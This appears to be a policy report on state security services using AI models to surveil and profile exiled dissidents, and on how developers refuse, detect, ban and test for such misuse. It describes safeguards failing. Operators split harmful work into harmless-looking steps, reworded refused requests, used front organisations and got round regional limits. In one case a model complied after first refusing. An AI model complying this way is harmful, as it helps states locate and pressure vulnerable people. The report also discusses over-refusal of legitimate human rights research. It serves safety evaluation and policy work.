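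People may also change their behaviour because they think a state could be watching. Harrison and Wisniak argue that people may stay away from protests and cultural events just because they know face recognition might identify them, even in countries that protect the right to attend. Belarus's threat to identify masked marchers could work through the same fear. Secret monitoring doesn't frighten its targets until they find out about it, however good the model is, so the level of fear doesn't always follow the amount of AI surveillance.

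The Citizen Lab's interviews with exiles are still the best evidence that these campaigns silence people. Deibert adds that some victims abandoned devices and apps because they could not tell which were safe. But the Citizen Lab finished the interviews for its larger study in March 2024, nearly two years before the surveillance operations in Anthropic's report, so the interviews cannot show that AI silences more people.

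Harrison and Wisniak cite a finding that 40 percent of women journalists who reported digital threats or harassment had since stopped covering certain stories. The figure is not specific to exiles or to AI, and some journalists change subjects for other reasons.

Deibert predicts that AI will make digital repression more psychologically harmful and harder to refute. That is plausible, because an attacker with a detailed dossier can mention a target's street or sick parent in every message. But more messages won't necessarily frighten people more, since some may stop reading after the tenth and others may have given up their activism after the first. No study appears to compare exiles who received AI-assisted threats with exiles who received ordinary ones.

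### Threat reports as evidence

AI companies' threat reports have greatly improved this debate by supplying concrete cases. According to the digest, Pundyk and colleagues observe that earlier warnings about AI and transnational repression offered few such cases and mostly extrapolated from what the technology could do. But the reports are a poor basis for estimating how common the practice is or how much it has grown.

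Each AI company sees only the activity on its own service. If an operator collects messages with other software, has Claude analyse them and passes the result to a colleague, Anthropic sees only the analysis. Anthropic linked one influence operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The actor compiled files on members of the European Parliament, journalists and UN experts, and the instructions named senior Emirati officials as the intended readers. Even in this case, Anthropic could not confirm that any of the files reached those officials.

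The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. A collection of the most novel cases will make the change look larger than a collection of typical ones would. It will also leave out operators who were too careful to catch and those whose requests were too routine to include. If Anthropic publishes twice as many surveillance cases next year, the reason could be more surveillance, better detection or a larger team of investigators.

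Commercial and policy interests affect the reports too. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* describes how some security professionals try to learn from AI companies' disclosures while others dismiss them as marketing noise. Anthropic has reasons to present its models as powerful and its investigators as vigilant. The Next Web notes that Anthropic also uses the September report to accuse the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models. From tests published alongside the report, Anthropic concludes that safety measures on its own platform are necessary, and it warns about Chinese open-weight models, which compete with Claude. These conclusions may be correct, but Anthropic sells a closed model and benefits if governments believe them.

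A company's interests can also lead it to say too little, for example about a case that would embarrass it or offend a government. Statements that make a company look bad are therefore more credible, such as Anthropic's admissions that its safeguards failed in some of these cases. Claims that outsiders can check also deserve more trust. OpenAI could match a user's description of a smear campaign to real posts, but nobody outside Anthropic can check how many teams of analysts a Chinese office once employed.

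Reports from more companies would help only if they were comparable. Pundyk and colleagues think OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have probably encountered similar operations, but find no standardised reports to judge by. Companies could use a common format to state how many cases they investigated, how many they published and why they left out the rest.

### What would measure uplift

Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. To measure it, researchers need to know what the actor could have done without AI, which the surveillance cases seldom reveal. For dossiers, one workable measure would be:

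Uplift = correct files per staff hour with AI ÷ correct files per staff hour with existing tools

In the example of the ten analysts, spending half an hour per file checking the model's work raises output fivefold, from 32 files a day to 160. Suppose that 95 percent of the files were right when the analysts read everything and 80 percent when they only checked the model. Uplift, counted in correct files, would then be 128 ÷ 30.4, or about 4.2. If ordinary search software had already let the analysts finish 64 files a day with the same accuracy as unaided reading, the uplift from AI would be only about 2.1. A study that compares AI with unaided reading would therefore overstate the gain for a state that already has such software.

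Researchers could get real values by randomly assigning trained analysts to work with or without a model on files about fictional people. To learn whether states reach more people, they would need real target lists from before and after an agency adopted AI. AI companies could help by publishing how many different people each operation named, and how many of them were private citizens, without giving the names. Leaked police files might supply the figures from before the agency adopted AI.

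The effect on exiles is harder to isolate, but one way to estimate it is to compare groups whose languages AI models handle well with groups whose languages they handle badly. Suppose that Uyghur exiles reported 40 attacks a year before models became fluent in Uyghur and 70 afterwards, while reports from another diaspora, whose language the models still handled badly, rose from 40 to 55. The second group's increase of 15 would be attributed to other changes, such as worsening politics, and the other 15 attacks in the Uyghur increase would be the estimate of AI's contribution. This method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, so a new crackdown in Xinjiang could invalidate the estimate.

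Researchers could also compare the threats people received before and after an AI company banned an operator's account, because the company knows exactly when the operator lost access. If the operator's targets received fewer threats in the weeks after the ban, the model probably contributed to the earlier ones. If nothing changed, the operator may have switched to another model or never needed one. The company would have to tell the researchers, in confidence, whom the operator had targeted, and those people would have to agree to take part.

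All of these comparisons need better records of attacks on exiles. *Confronting Transnational Human Rights Violations* argues that a lack of systematic monitoring and data collection holds back evidence-based policy. Deibert wants Canada to set up an easy-to-use hotline for victims, and its records could fill part of the gap. But a new hotline would itself make reports increase, even if attacks did not, so researchers would also have to survey the same exiles every year, including those who never call.

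## How developers refuse, detect and ban

An AI company can try to keep a security service from using its model against exiled dissidents by forbidding such use in its terms, training the model to refuse, blocking requests with separate software, or declining to open an account. If those measures fail, its investigators can notice what an account is doing, close it and share what they learned. In most published cases the earlier measures failed at least partly, because operators who give up after one refusal seldom appear in threat reports. The cases are therefore more useful for learning how safeguards fail than for estimating how often they do.

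### Usage policies

A usage policy is the set of rules customers accept when they use a model. It doesn't prevent misuse by itself, but it gives the developer grounds for a ban.

Of the three large American developers compared here, Anthropic has the most detailed rules on surveillance. Its *Usage Policy* says customers may not "target or track a person or their property without that person's consent", which includes monitoring someone's online activities or analysing data collected earlier. It also forbids building or improving surveillance tools, and unmasking pseudonymous people or compiling dossiers "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026, so the surveillance operators Anthropic caught between January and July broke an earlier version.

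OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". A police unit that collects an exile's public posts could argue that the posts are neither private nor sensitive. The unit would find it harder to get around OpenAI's bans on profiling people by their social behaviour or personal traits, and on law enforcement and intelligence uses "without our review and approval".

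Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent", but Google may make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

All three companies can therefore allow some uses that their rules would otherwise forbid. Anthropic may agree different restrictions with a government customer if it considers the safeguards adequate. Gizmodo, a technology news site, reported that an earlier version of Anthropic's policy had fewer exceptions than its competitors' and had caused problems for the FBI and the US immigration enforcement agency. OpenAI requires approved government customers to follow principles that include limits on mass domestic surveillance. A limit on domestic surveillance would not protect an exile living abroad, although OpenAI also forbids using its services to interfere with human rights.

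Developers of open-weight models put their rules in a licence, and these rules tend to be looser. The licence on the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* has detailed conditions for companies with large revenues but none on surveillance. It says use of the model "must comply with applicable laws and regulations", which hardly restrains a security service acting under its own government's laws. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* does forbid collecting or inferring private or sensitive information about individuals, unless the user has "obtained the right to do so in accordance with applicable law", but a government can give its own police that right.

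Responsible-AI licences commonly restrict uses in justice, policing and asylum, such as predicting that somebody will commit a crime. Seth Hays, writing for CEPA, an American think tank, points out that DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model has no such restriction. He thinks the omission suggests that DeepSeek is aligned with China's authorities. This is weak evidence, since traditional open-source licences don't restrict these uses either, and DeepSeek could hardly enforce a restriction on downloaded copies.

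### Trained refusals

Developers train a model to refuse by giving it many examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding it when it declines such requests. The model then tends to refuse similar requests. It normally judges a request from the conversation alone and cannot check who is asking.

In five of the published cases, the model refused some requests and fulfilled others:

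| Operation | What the model refused | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| "Cyber special operations" (ChatGPT) | Planning a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi | Edited status reports, including one on that campaign |
| Recruitment in Syria, GTG-14010 (Claude) | Covert interrogation; fake personas on a large scale | Profiled possible informants, wrote and translated messages |
| Chinese police and state security, GTG-14021 (Claude) | A weekly report on suppressing unrest, at first | Named ten people for "control" after further prompting; wrote daily briefings on exiles |
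| Iranian surveillance units, GTG-34007 (Claude) | Explicit profiling and propaganda | Fulfilled many requests for surveillance software |
| Iranian spyware developer, GTG-30006 (Claude) | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Helped with parts that looked harmless on their own |

ChatGPT also gave a mixed response to the Chinese social media team that asked it for insults against Li Ying. Anthropic mentions no refusals in its accounts of the dossiers on religious figures, the briefings scored for political sensitivity, the S2T platform or Lakana 360, though these short public summaries may omit some.

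ChatGPT refused to refine the six-part plan against Takaichi, which included using fake email accounts to pose as foreign residents and send complaints to Japanese politicians. But it later polished the status report, which covered every part of the plan except praising conditions in Inner Mongolia.

Polishing the report probably helped the operators very little, but OpenAI learned a good deal from it because the text contained the hashtag that investigators then traced online. If OpenAI had closed the account on the day of the refusal, it might never have learned that the campaign took place. OpenAI does not give the date of the ban or say whether anyone at the company was watching the account at the time.

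The refusal figure for GTG-30006 is less reassuring than it sounds because it covers only direct, openly malicious requests, and Anthropic does not report how many there were. Its safeguards were less consistent when the developer divided the work into smaller tasks over later sessions. For example, a developer might make 100 requests, of which ten are openly malicious and 90 look like ordinary programming. A model that refuses nine of the ten and none of the others would refuse 90 percent of the openly malicious requests but still do 91 of the 100 tasks.

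Refusals also depended more on how blatant a request was than on how much harm it could do. In Syria, Claude declined to help with the covert interrogation but translated the recruitment conversations, which could put people in just as much danger. Each message in those conversations may have looked like a translation job.

### Why harmful requests look ordinary

A journalist covering Uyghur politics, a sociologist studying the diaspora and a secret police officer may all ask a model to summarise a week of posts or write a program that collects them, and their requests can be identical. For the same reason, Lermen and colleagues doubted that developers could block the separate steps of identifying a pseudonymous writer.

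Users may lie convincingly when asked who they are. In GTG-84002, the influence operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the actor created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The front published human rights reports that the state had written. Someone running such an organisation could tell a model that they worked for a human rights group and cite its publications as evidence.

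In some failures, Claude had enough context to recognise the purpose of the work. In GTG-14022, the operator openly instructed it to act as an analyst serving the Chinese government. In GTG-14020, the templates had a space for exploitable leverage over each person. Better training could plausibly prevent similar failures. Anthropic says it is using its findings from GTG-14021 to train its models and develop new safeguards. Training is less likely to help with a request for a web form, which may contain no sign of what the form is for.

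Even an open instruction can be ambiguous on its own. A scholar of Chinese propaganda might have a model imitate an official briefing to study its style, but would have much less reason to produce one every working day from fresh news, with recommendations for particular ministries. A company has to look at more than one conversation to see that difference.

### Misuse classifiers

Misuse classifiers score requests or outputs for signs of harm. If a score passes a threshold, the company can block the answer or have a person review it. Because a classifier is separate from the main model, it may still catch an operator who persuades the model to comply. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also blocks more legitimate work.

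Anthropic describes "real-time safeguards" that may block or limit some outputs, and notes that a block does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. Cybersecurity and life science professionals can apply for adjusted safeguards, which suggests that the blocks are strictest in those fields. Anthropic does not state whether the blocks also cover surveillance. Google says on the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it uses automated systems and human review. Its examples of misuse include using somebody's image without consent.

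None of these companies' policies or threat reports gives a success rate for classifiers on surveillance requests. Anthropic admits that in one of the GTG-14021 operations Claude "complied across many sessions without intervention", so any automated checks on those sessions did not stop the work. A classifier that judges each message separately has much the same difficulty as the model, because a translation that looks harmless to the model also looks harmless to the classifier.

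### Limits on who may open an account

A company can try to block security services before they send any requests. Anthropic offers its models only in certain countries and forbids customers from passing on access to people elsewhere. OpenAI requires prior approval for any service that gives others direct access to its models.

The published cases show that users can get past such limits. A Chinese police unit got past Anthropic's and used Claude Code. The developer in GTG-30006 worked from free accounts spread across 16 organisations, each with a single user. Anthropic eventually found both, but only after they had signed up.

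Stricter identity checks would make repeated sign-ups harder. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* reports that Anthropic updated its terms in July 2026 to allow such checks on consumer accounts. Some may involve a live selfie or facial measurements, which the company Persona processes for Anthropic. The change does not apply to commercial plans.

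Regional restrictions and identity checks can both hurt the people they are meant to protect. Anthropic banned the two Iranian surveillance units partly for breaking its policy on supported regions, and a dissident in Tehran who reaches Claude through a VPN presumably breaks the same policy. An exile who has spent years keeping their name and face separate from their writing may not want to give an American company their ID and a selfie, even if it handles them carefully, while a state agency can have an employee with no public profile complete the check.

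### Investigating accounts over time

Investigators can combine signs that mean little separately. The basic calculation is:

Odds after the evidence = odds before it × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Each L is the number of times more common a sign is among accounts that belong to security services than among other accounts. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to a security service, and that investigators find three signs:

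| Evidence so far | Chance that the account belongs to a security service |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| Daily summaries of exiles' posts (L = 100) | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Also a fixed official template (L = 50) | about 1 in 21 |
| Also a technical link to a banned account (L = 40) | about 2 in 3 |

A company that banned every account showing the first sign would be wrong about 999 times in 1,000. If it banned only accounts showing all three signs, it would still be wrong about a third of the time, so a person should review each account before the company acts. The calculation assumes that the signs are independent, but often they aren't. For example, an exile news agency that summarises posts every day may also put them in a fixed template, so the second sign adds less evidence than the table shows.

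In GTG-14022, Anthropic's investigators accumulated evidence across accounts. They used shared infrastructure to connect a second group of accounts to the same actor, then began mapping a wider network. They had less need to infer the operators' purpose when the operators wrote it down, as the state security bureau did in its manual. More discreet operators would leave fewer clues.

Detecting misuse quickly matters as much as detecting it accurately, because a dossier remains useful after the developer bans the account that produced it. Anthropic stopped the S2T platform at the pilot stage. It caught other operations only after they had become routine, and it does not report how long the surveillance operations had run before it banned them.

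### Bans

Anthropic may warn a customer or restrict an account before closing it, but it banned the accounts in every surveillance case it reported. The bans immediately cut off access to Claude, though tools that ran on the operators' own machines, such as Lakana 360, kept working.

A banned operator may come back under another name. Anthropic forbids this and says it now tracks the "digital signature" of the actors in GTG-14010 and GTG-14021 to recognise them if they return. It does not report whether any have returned. Operators can also move to a model that no company monitors, and Jacob Klein says some have. For an operator with little hardware or technical skill, even moving to a somewhat worse model takes time.

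Companies also ban people by mistake. OpenAI lets users appeal, but an exile who writes under a pseudonym might have to explain their work, and possibly reveal their identity, to get their account back.

### Sharing indicators

An indicator is a trace, such as a web domain, an account name or an unusual phrase, that helps others recognise an operation. Social media platforms and email providers can use indicators to find the posts and phishing messages that the AI company cannot see.

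Anthropic says it shared identifiers and intelligence with industry partners and authorities "as appropriate" when a surveillance operation extended beyond its own service. It says it gave indicators from the S2T case to partners who track surveillance vendors, and shared its findings on GTG-30006 with public and private organisations. Its descriptions of the four Chinese surveillance cases do not mention sharing with anyone, so outsiders cannot tell whether Canadian authorities learned that a Chinese state security bureau had asked for the route of a march in Vancouver, or whether the marchers were told.

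Anthropic also published indicators for other investigators to use, including the vocabulary and document templates of the unit that compiled dossiers on religious figures. Careless use of such lists can harm bystanders. The S2T list includes hashtags that S2T followed, and Anthropic warns that these do not identify the actor. A social media platform that ignored the warning could restrict the ordinary Iranians whom S2T was trying to profile.

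### Costs for investigators and exiles

Human rights investigators often do work that looks like surveillance. They compare photographs to identify an officer who beat prisoners, trace the owner of an anonymous account that threatens exiles, and keep files on officials. A model trained to refuse requests for dossiers may also refuse to help with this work.

Anthropic's rules leave such investigators in an uncertain position. The ban on unmasking people applies only if the purpose is to harass, surveil or harm them, and an investigator can honestly deny having that purpose. But the ban on tracking people without their consent, which includes face recognition, applies whatever the purpose, and a torturer is very unlikely to consent. Anthropic exempts journalism that does not serve a prohibited purpose, but does not mention human rights research. An access programme like the one for cybersecurity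 professionals might help established groups, though small exile organisations could find it hard to prove who they are. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's threat report gives the number of legitimate requests that a model wrongly refused, so it is unclear how common such refusals are.

Monitoring can intrude on dissidents' privacy, because to notice a pattern across many sessions, a company must keep records of users' conversations, including those of dissidents, and examine some of them. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists enforcing its terms among the reasons for using personal data. Exiles may even attract more attention than other users, because they ask about the same people, protests and police units as the agencies pursuing them. For example, a system that looks for requests about Uyghur activists will also pick up requests that those activists make about one another.

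How a company responds to what it notices depends on its staff and their interests. In a 2026 investigation for the magazine The American Prospect, Boguslaw reports that Anthropic monitors protests near its executives and property. In a podcast interview, the manager of the company's security operations centre said that a contractor, Samdesk, had warned that a protest would start early. With an hour's notice, Anthropic took an executive into a hotel by a service entrance. A job advertisement for an intelligence specialist listed "activism" among the threats to track, alongside terrorism and crime. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

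The Samdesk alert and the Chinese bureau's question about the Vancouver march both concerned when or where a protest would happen. Anthropic used the alert to avoid the protesters, whereas the bureau was also profiling individual activists abroad. This difference is less clear when Anthropic tracks individuals. The company told The Wall Street Journal that it uses a "person-of-interest process" to track worrying behaviour over time, and said this helps it notice escalation early. Boguslaw does not report that Anthropic used Claude for this work or searched users' conversations to find activists.

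In one case, though, Anthropic told San Francisco police that a man had written to Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights". According to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, police did not arrest him, and he later said he had been joking. Anthropic declined to give police the messages, citing internal policy. This partly protected the man's privacy, but police had to rely on the company's description of what he had written.

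Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for Anthropic, because a company that stays silent may be liable if an attack follows. He also expects growing pressure on AI companies to report people who should not be police targets. An exile who asks a model to translate messages from a relative in an armed group, for example, may look dangerous to a reviewer who knows little about the conflict.

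## Testing models for this kind of misuse

Threat reports cannot show how often a company's safeguards fail. Testers can measure this, because they know which of their own requests are harmful. They can run three kinds of test:

- A capability test measures how well a model does a task, such as linking accounts, whether or not it would normally agree to.
- A willingness test measures how often a model helps when someone asks for something harmful.
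- A service test measures how much a persistent user gets done despite everything the company has in place, including classifiers, investigators and bans.

One model can get very different results on tests of capability, refusal and detection of misuse. It may be excellent at linking accounts but refuse nearly every request to do so, and a company whose model seldom refuses may still catch most abusers within a day.

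### Capability tests

Anthropic's experiments on linking accounts and locating people were capability tests. The tweets in the location test had been public since 2010, so a model might have memorized them in training. To check, Anthropic gave each model the pseudonyms of 185 users without their posts. No model was more accurate than guessing New York for every user.

Anthropic is cautious about testing what the models could do if they were free to identify people and compile files on them. A realistic test of finding people in hiding would be close to a tool for finding them, so the caution is reasonable, but it leaves a gap in the public evidence.

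Anthropic tests a model's ability to conduct influence operations by having it plan and run a simulated covert campaign as an agent. The test uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, with reduced safety training, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Claude Opus 5.5 did better on this test than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1, according to the Opus 5.5 *System Card* (2026), the report on the model's tests that Anthropic published on release. The campaign's targets are also simulated, so the test cannot show whether real exiles would be deceived.

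### Willingness to answer single requests

The simplest test of whether a model will help with misuse uses standalone prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. One set of prompts clearly breaks Anthropic's rules, and another is sensitive but legitimate, to measure how often the model refuses unnecessarily. Anthropic does not say how many prompts it used.

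Anthropic tests the models through its programming interface (API) and on its consumer site, Claude.ai. Only the tests on Claude.ai include a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a user's messages.

| Model | Harmless answers to harmful requests, API | The same, Claude.ai | Legitimate requests refused, API | The same, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
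| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | – | 0.03% | – |

Fable 5.1 failed on about one harmful request in 19 through the API and one in 213 on Claude.ai. The API figure is probably more relevant to surveillance, since anyone building an automated monitoring system would need API access.

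A user can also reword a refused request and try again. If ten versions of a request each had an independent 5.33 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.9467¹⁰, or 42 percent. On Claude.ai, the chance of at least one success in ten would be about 5 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that firmly refuses a request will often refuse a rewording too, but the calculation shows why a high score on single prompts is weak evidence of how a model will respond to a persistent user.

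These combined rates are also a poor guide to results on surveillance in particular. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. If the 16 areas counted equally, a 16-point drop in one would lower the combined rate by only one point.

### Willingness over a conversation

Anthropic tests models in longer conversations, with a separate category for tracking and surveillance. Its policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

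For the release of Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Anthropic substantially revised the surveillance conversations to keep up with changing threats. It found Sonnet 5 broadly comparable to Sonnet 4.6 across its conversation tests. Anthropic did not run the revised test on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at that point because it had withdrawn them in response to a US export control directive.

Anthropic reported that Opus 5, released in July, behaved much like Opus 4.8 in the conversation tests. On September 1, it reported that Mythos 5.1, without a system prompt, was somewhat worse than Mythos 5 at refusing tracking and surveillance requests, though the Claude.ai system prompt reduced the problem. Three weeks later, it reported that Opus 5.5 had also become somewhat worse at refusing requests related to both surveillance and influence operations. Between the two releases, Anthropic published its threat report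 on real surveillance operations, which it had recently shut down. The tests leave out the classifiers and investigators that Anthropic uses in its live service.

The September card for Mythos 5.1 also introduced test conversations about influence operations, ten for each of 16 scenarios. The scenarios include inventing networks of fictitious citizens, adapting a state's narratives for new audiences, and profiling dissidents and activists. Some harmful requests look like ordinary work, such as debugging code, classifying posts or editing copy. Anthropic counts partial help towards a harmful result as a failure, even if the model stops before completing the task.

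This scoring rule makes a large difference. In one surveillance conversation, Sonnet 5 designed categories for profiling people but declined to sort social media posts into them. Anthropic presented this as an improvement, because the model had distinguished between designing the categories and applying them to real posts. Under the stricter rule for influence operations, the same response might count as a failure, because an operator who had the categories could use another model to sort the posts.

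Small changes in these scores are hard to interpret. If a model behaved appropriately in 80 percent of 160 independent conversations, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 6 points either way. But conversations built on the same scenario will resemble one another. If the test used 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and all ten always had the same outcome, it would in effect have only 16 results, and the margin would be about 20 points.

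Anthropic's experts also read the conversations and found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes agreed to things it had earlier refused. It was also somewhat more likely than Mythos 5 to comply when given a respectable explanation, such as academic research. Real operators have benefited from similar weaknesses. For example, Claude named ten people for "control" after first refusing. In influence operations, though, Mythos 5.1 helped with a campaign's messages but declined to write the posting schedule and false account histories that would have made the campaign's accounts look independent.

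Anthropic wrote the scenarios and the scoring rules itself, so nobody can directly compare its results with OpenAI's or Google's. Vague descriptions of tests also make comparison harder. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI reported a fall from 99.8 to 96.3 percent between two of its models on one test without explaining exactly what the test measured. He adds that a score of 99.8 percent is too high for a realistic test. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared how transparent and verifiable the three companies' system cards were, but it did not test the models.

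### A request made of ordinary steps

Suppose the members of a gardening club have posted on an open forum for years, and the club's secretary is planning a reunion. The secretary asks a model to:

1. translate the posts into English;
2. list each member's home town, job and any relatives they mention;
3. note who posts most and who usually replies to whom;
4. write half a page about each of the ten most active members.

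A model should help with this. But if the forum belonged to exiles and the user worked for the police, the result would be ten short dossiers, including relatives the police could put pressure on. A test for openly repressive wording, such as a request to "suppress dissidents", would pass all four answers in both cases.

Refusing would not solve the problem, because the model would then not help the gardeners either. The model might detect that the posts discuss prison camps and arrested brothers rather than gardening, and a good test would check whether it then becomes more careful. Even in that case, the user might have a legitimate purpose, such as researching the history of the diaspora.

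Anthropic's newer test conversations cover part of this problem by including tasks that look ordinary. But the model gets a chance to stop in these tests because the simulated users gradually reveal that they mean to deceive, which a real operator may never do.

### Testing the whole service

For hacking, Anthropic already commissions tests that more closely resemble what a persistent operator would do. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. It reported 11 possible successes. Anthropic judged one to be permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, without showing the model the target or the overall aim. Six of these attempts produced no working attack, and the other four produced one only with a weaker model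 supplying the critical steps.

Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable attacks on their own, which would make Fable 5.1's contribution less important. The result is still a warning for anyone designing a surveillance test, because each model's share of a dossier might look acceptable. Testers would have to examine the finished dossier as well as the separate answers.

In another hacking test, a second model plays the attacker and gets 400 calls to the model under test. The attacking model gets feedback on which requests the safeguards blocked and can go back and try another way. This setup may be enough to test a single attack, but surveillance can continue for months with few requests. An office that wants one briefing per working day needs only about 250 requests a year.

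A test of how well an AI service detects surveillance would have to simulate weeks of activity and measure how much work the operator finished before the company noticed. Suppose an office produces ten dossiers a day and the company has a 5 percent chance of detecting it each day. Detection would take 20 days on average, and by then the office would have produced about 200 dossiers. Raising the daily chance to 10 percent would halve that number.

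Anthropic announced in September that it had introduced new classifiers to block the use of its models for surveillance and weapons development. Its system-card scores for surveillance do not reflect these classifiers, because the tests were run without such safeguards. Anthropic says its live safeguards helped offset the declines in Mythos 5.1, but does not say by how much.

### Thresholds in risk frameworks

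Some developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commit to stronger precautions once a model reaches them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) updates the company's thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. These thresholds are part of a policy on catastrophic risks, whereas transnational repression usually harms people one at a time.

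Anthropic's threshold for "harmful manipulation" comes closer to covering this kind of misuse. In the simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range associated with that threshold's second tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test no longer appeared hard enough to distinguish between strong models and because it involved no real people. But a model can secretly compile dossiers without manipulating anyone, so it could be very useful to a security service without approaching this threshold.

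No developer or government institute appears to test for transnational repression by name. Anthropic's closest published test covers profiling dissidents and activists, which it includes under influence operations. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested Mythos 5.2, but *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists that work under the system card's chapter on alignment, not the one on harmful requests.

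A new capability threshold might achieve little, since weaker models were already useful to the operators Anthropic caught. A developer could instead commit to a minimum result in a service test, and delay a release or add safeguards if a new model fell short. Under such a commitment, the developer would have had to decide what to do about the September declines if they had also appeared with the live safeguards on.

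### What a suitable test would need

Anthropic's single-prompt test includes languages used by many of the officers who might write the requests, but not Uyghur, Tibetan or Persian, in which many of the people under surveillance write. A model may refuse a suspicious request in Chinese yet fail to understand that the attached Uyghur posts come from frightened relatives of prisoners. Testers should therefore vary the officer's language and the exiles' language independently. Native speakers should write the posts about fictional people, since the artificial posts in Anthropic's account-linking test were sometimes unnatural.

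The test should follow a project from the collected posts to the finished dossier, across several sessions and accounts. It should also include legitimate projects made of the same steps, such as a human rights group's file on a prison official. Anthropic does test legitimate prompts, but a model can score well on a set of easy legitimate prompts and a set of blatantly harmful ones without being able to tell similar projects apart. Two invented services show the difference:

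| Service | Hostile projects stopped | Legitimate projects stopped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| B | 60% | 5% | 55 points |

Service A stops more hostile projects, mainly because it stops almost everything. Service B is much better at telling hostile projects from legitimate ones, but it lets four in ten hostile projects through. Which service is better for exiles depends on how much harm the hostile projects do and how much exiles gain from the legitimate ones.

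Testers would also need to compare the service with what a state could use instead. Suppose that in a week an office could complete:

- 20 correct dossiers with ordinary search and translation software;
- 60 with the best open-weight model;
- 70 with a closed model and its safeguards;
- 100 with the same closed model without safeguards.

The safeguards would reduce the closed model's uplift over ordinary software from 5 times to 3.5 times. The office could already reach 3 times with the open-weight model, so the safeguards would remove 30 of the 40 extra dossiers it could produce by using the closed model instead.

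If a new open-weight model then let the office complete 70 dossiers a week, stricter safeguards on the closed model would no longer limit a state that could run the new one. Those safeguards could still limit a police unit that lacked the hardware to run it, so the testers should repeat the comparison with a smaller open-weight model that the unit could run.

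## Warning targets, disclosing cases and legal duties

An AI company that bans a security service's account cannot take back the dossiers its model has already written. The people in them remain at risk and may never find out. Many are not the company's customers, so it may have no account or address to reach them through.

The surveillance chapter of Anthropic's September report does not mention contacting anyone the operators profiled. Anthropic did work with victims in a separate hacking case involving affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. Those victims were mostly companies, which are easier to identify than exiles and usually have staff who can act on a warning.

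Spyware victims are more likely to find out independently than people whose public posts have been compiled into a dossier. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Silenced by Surveillance* describes the case of Carine Kanimba, the daughter of the Rwandan dissident Paul Rusesabagina. An examination of her device found that Pegasus had probably been active while she met European officials to discuss her father's release from prison. A dossier leaves no trace on the target's phone, so the AI company may be the only outsider who knows it exists unless the operator's files leak.

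### The proposals in Just Security

Pundyk and colleagues proposed ways to close this gap in October 2026, in the online law and security journal Just Security. They want AI companies to track transnational repression as a separate threat, instead of filing it under domestic surveillance or influence operations. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, groups their other recommendations under disclosure and notification, detection and refusal, and preserving evidence.

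Anthropic's report spreads such cases over several chapters. The plan against the Uyghur Post is in the chapter on surveillance, while target databases that named Iranian opposition figures are in the one on influence operations. A separate category would make it easier to count the exiles affected. Companies would still need a rule for mixed cases, such as that of the Iranian units that mostly profiled people inside Iran but also picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

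The category would also make reports from different companies easier to compare. The anoni.net community suggests checking whether each company lists transnational repression separately, what it did about each operation, whether it told the targeted community and which records it kept.

Pundyk and colleagues suggest that companies flag the combination of monitoring social media, locating people, profiling their vulnerabilities and inferring their politics, rather than rely on openly repressive keywords. This could expose a repressive project even when each request looks ordinary, since a journalist might monitor posts and infer politics but would rarely need a list of who is short of money and where they live.

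A rule that required all four would miss many operations. In Anthropic's public descriptions, only the recruitment operation in Syria clearly combined them. The S2T platform recorded location and politics but apparently not personal vulnerabilities, and the daily briefings in GTG-14022 mostly scored news by political sensitivity. A rule that required only two would probably flag both operations, but also many election researchers, so staff would have to review the results.

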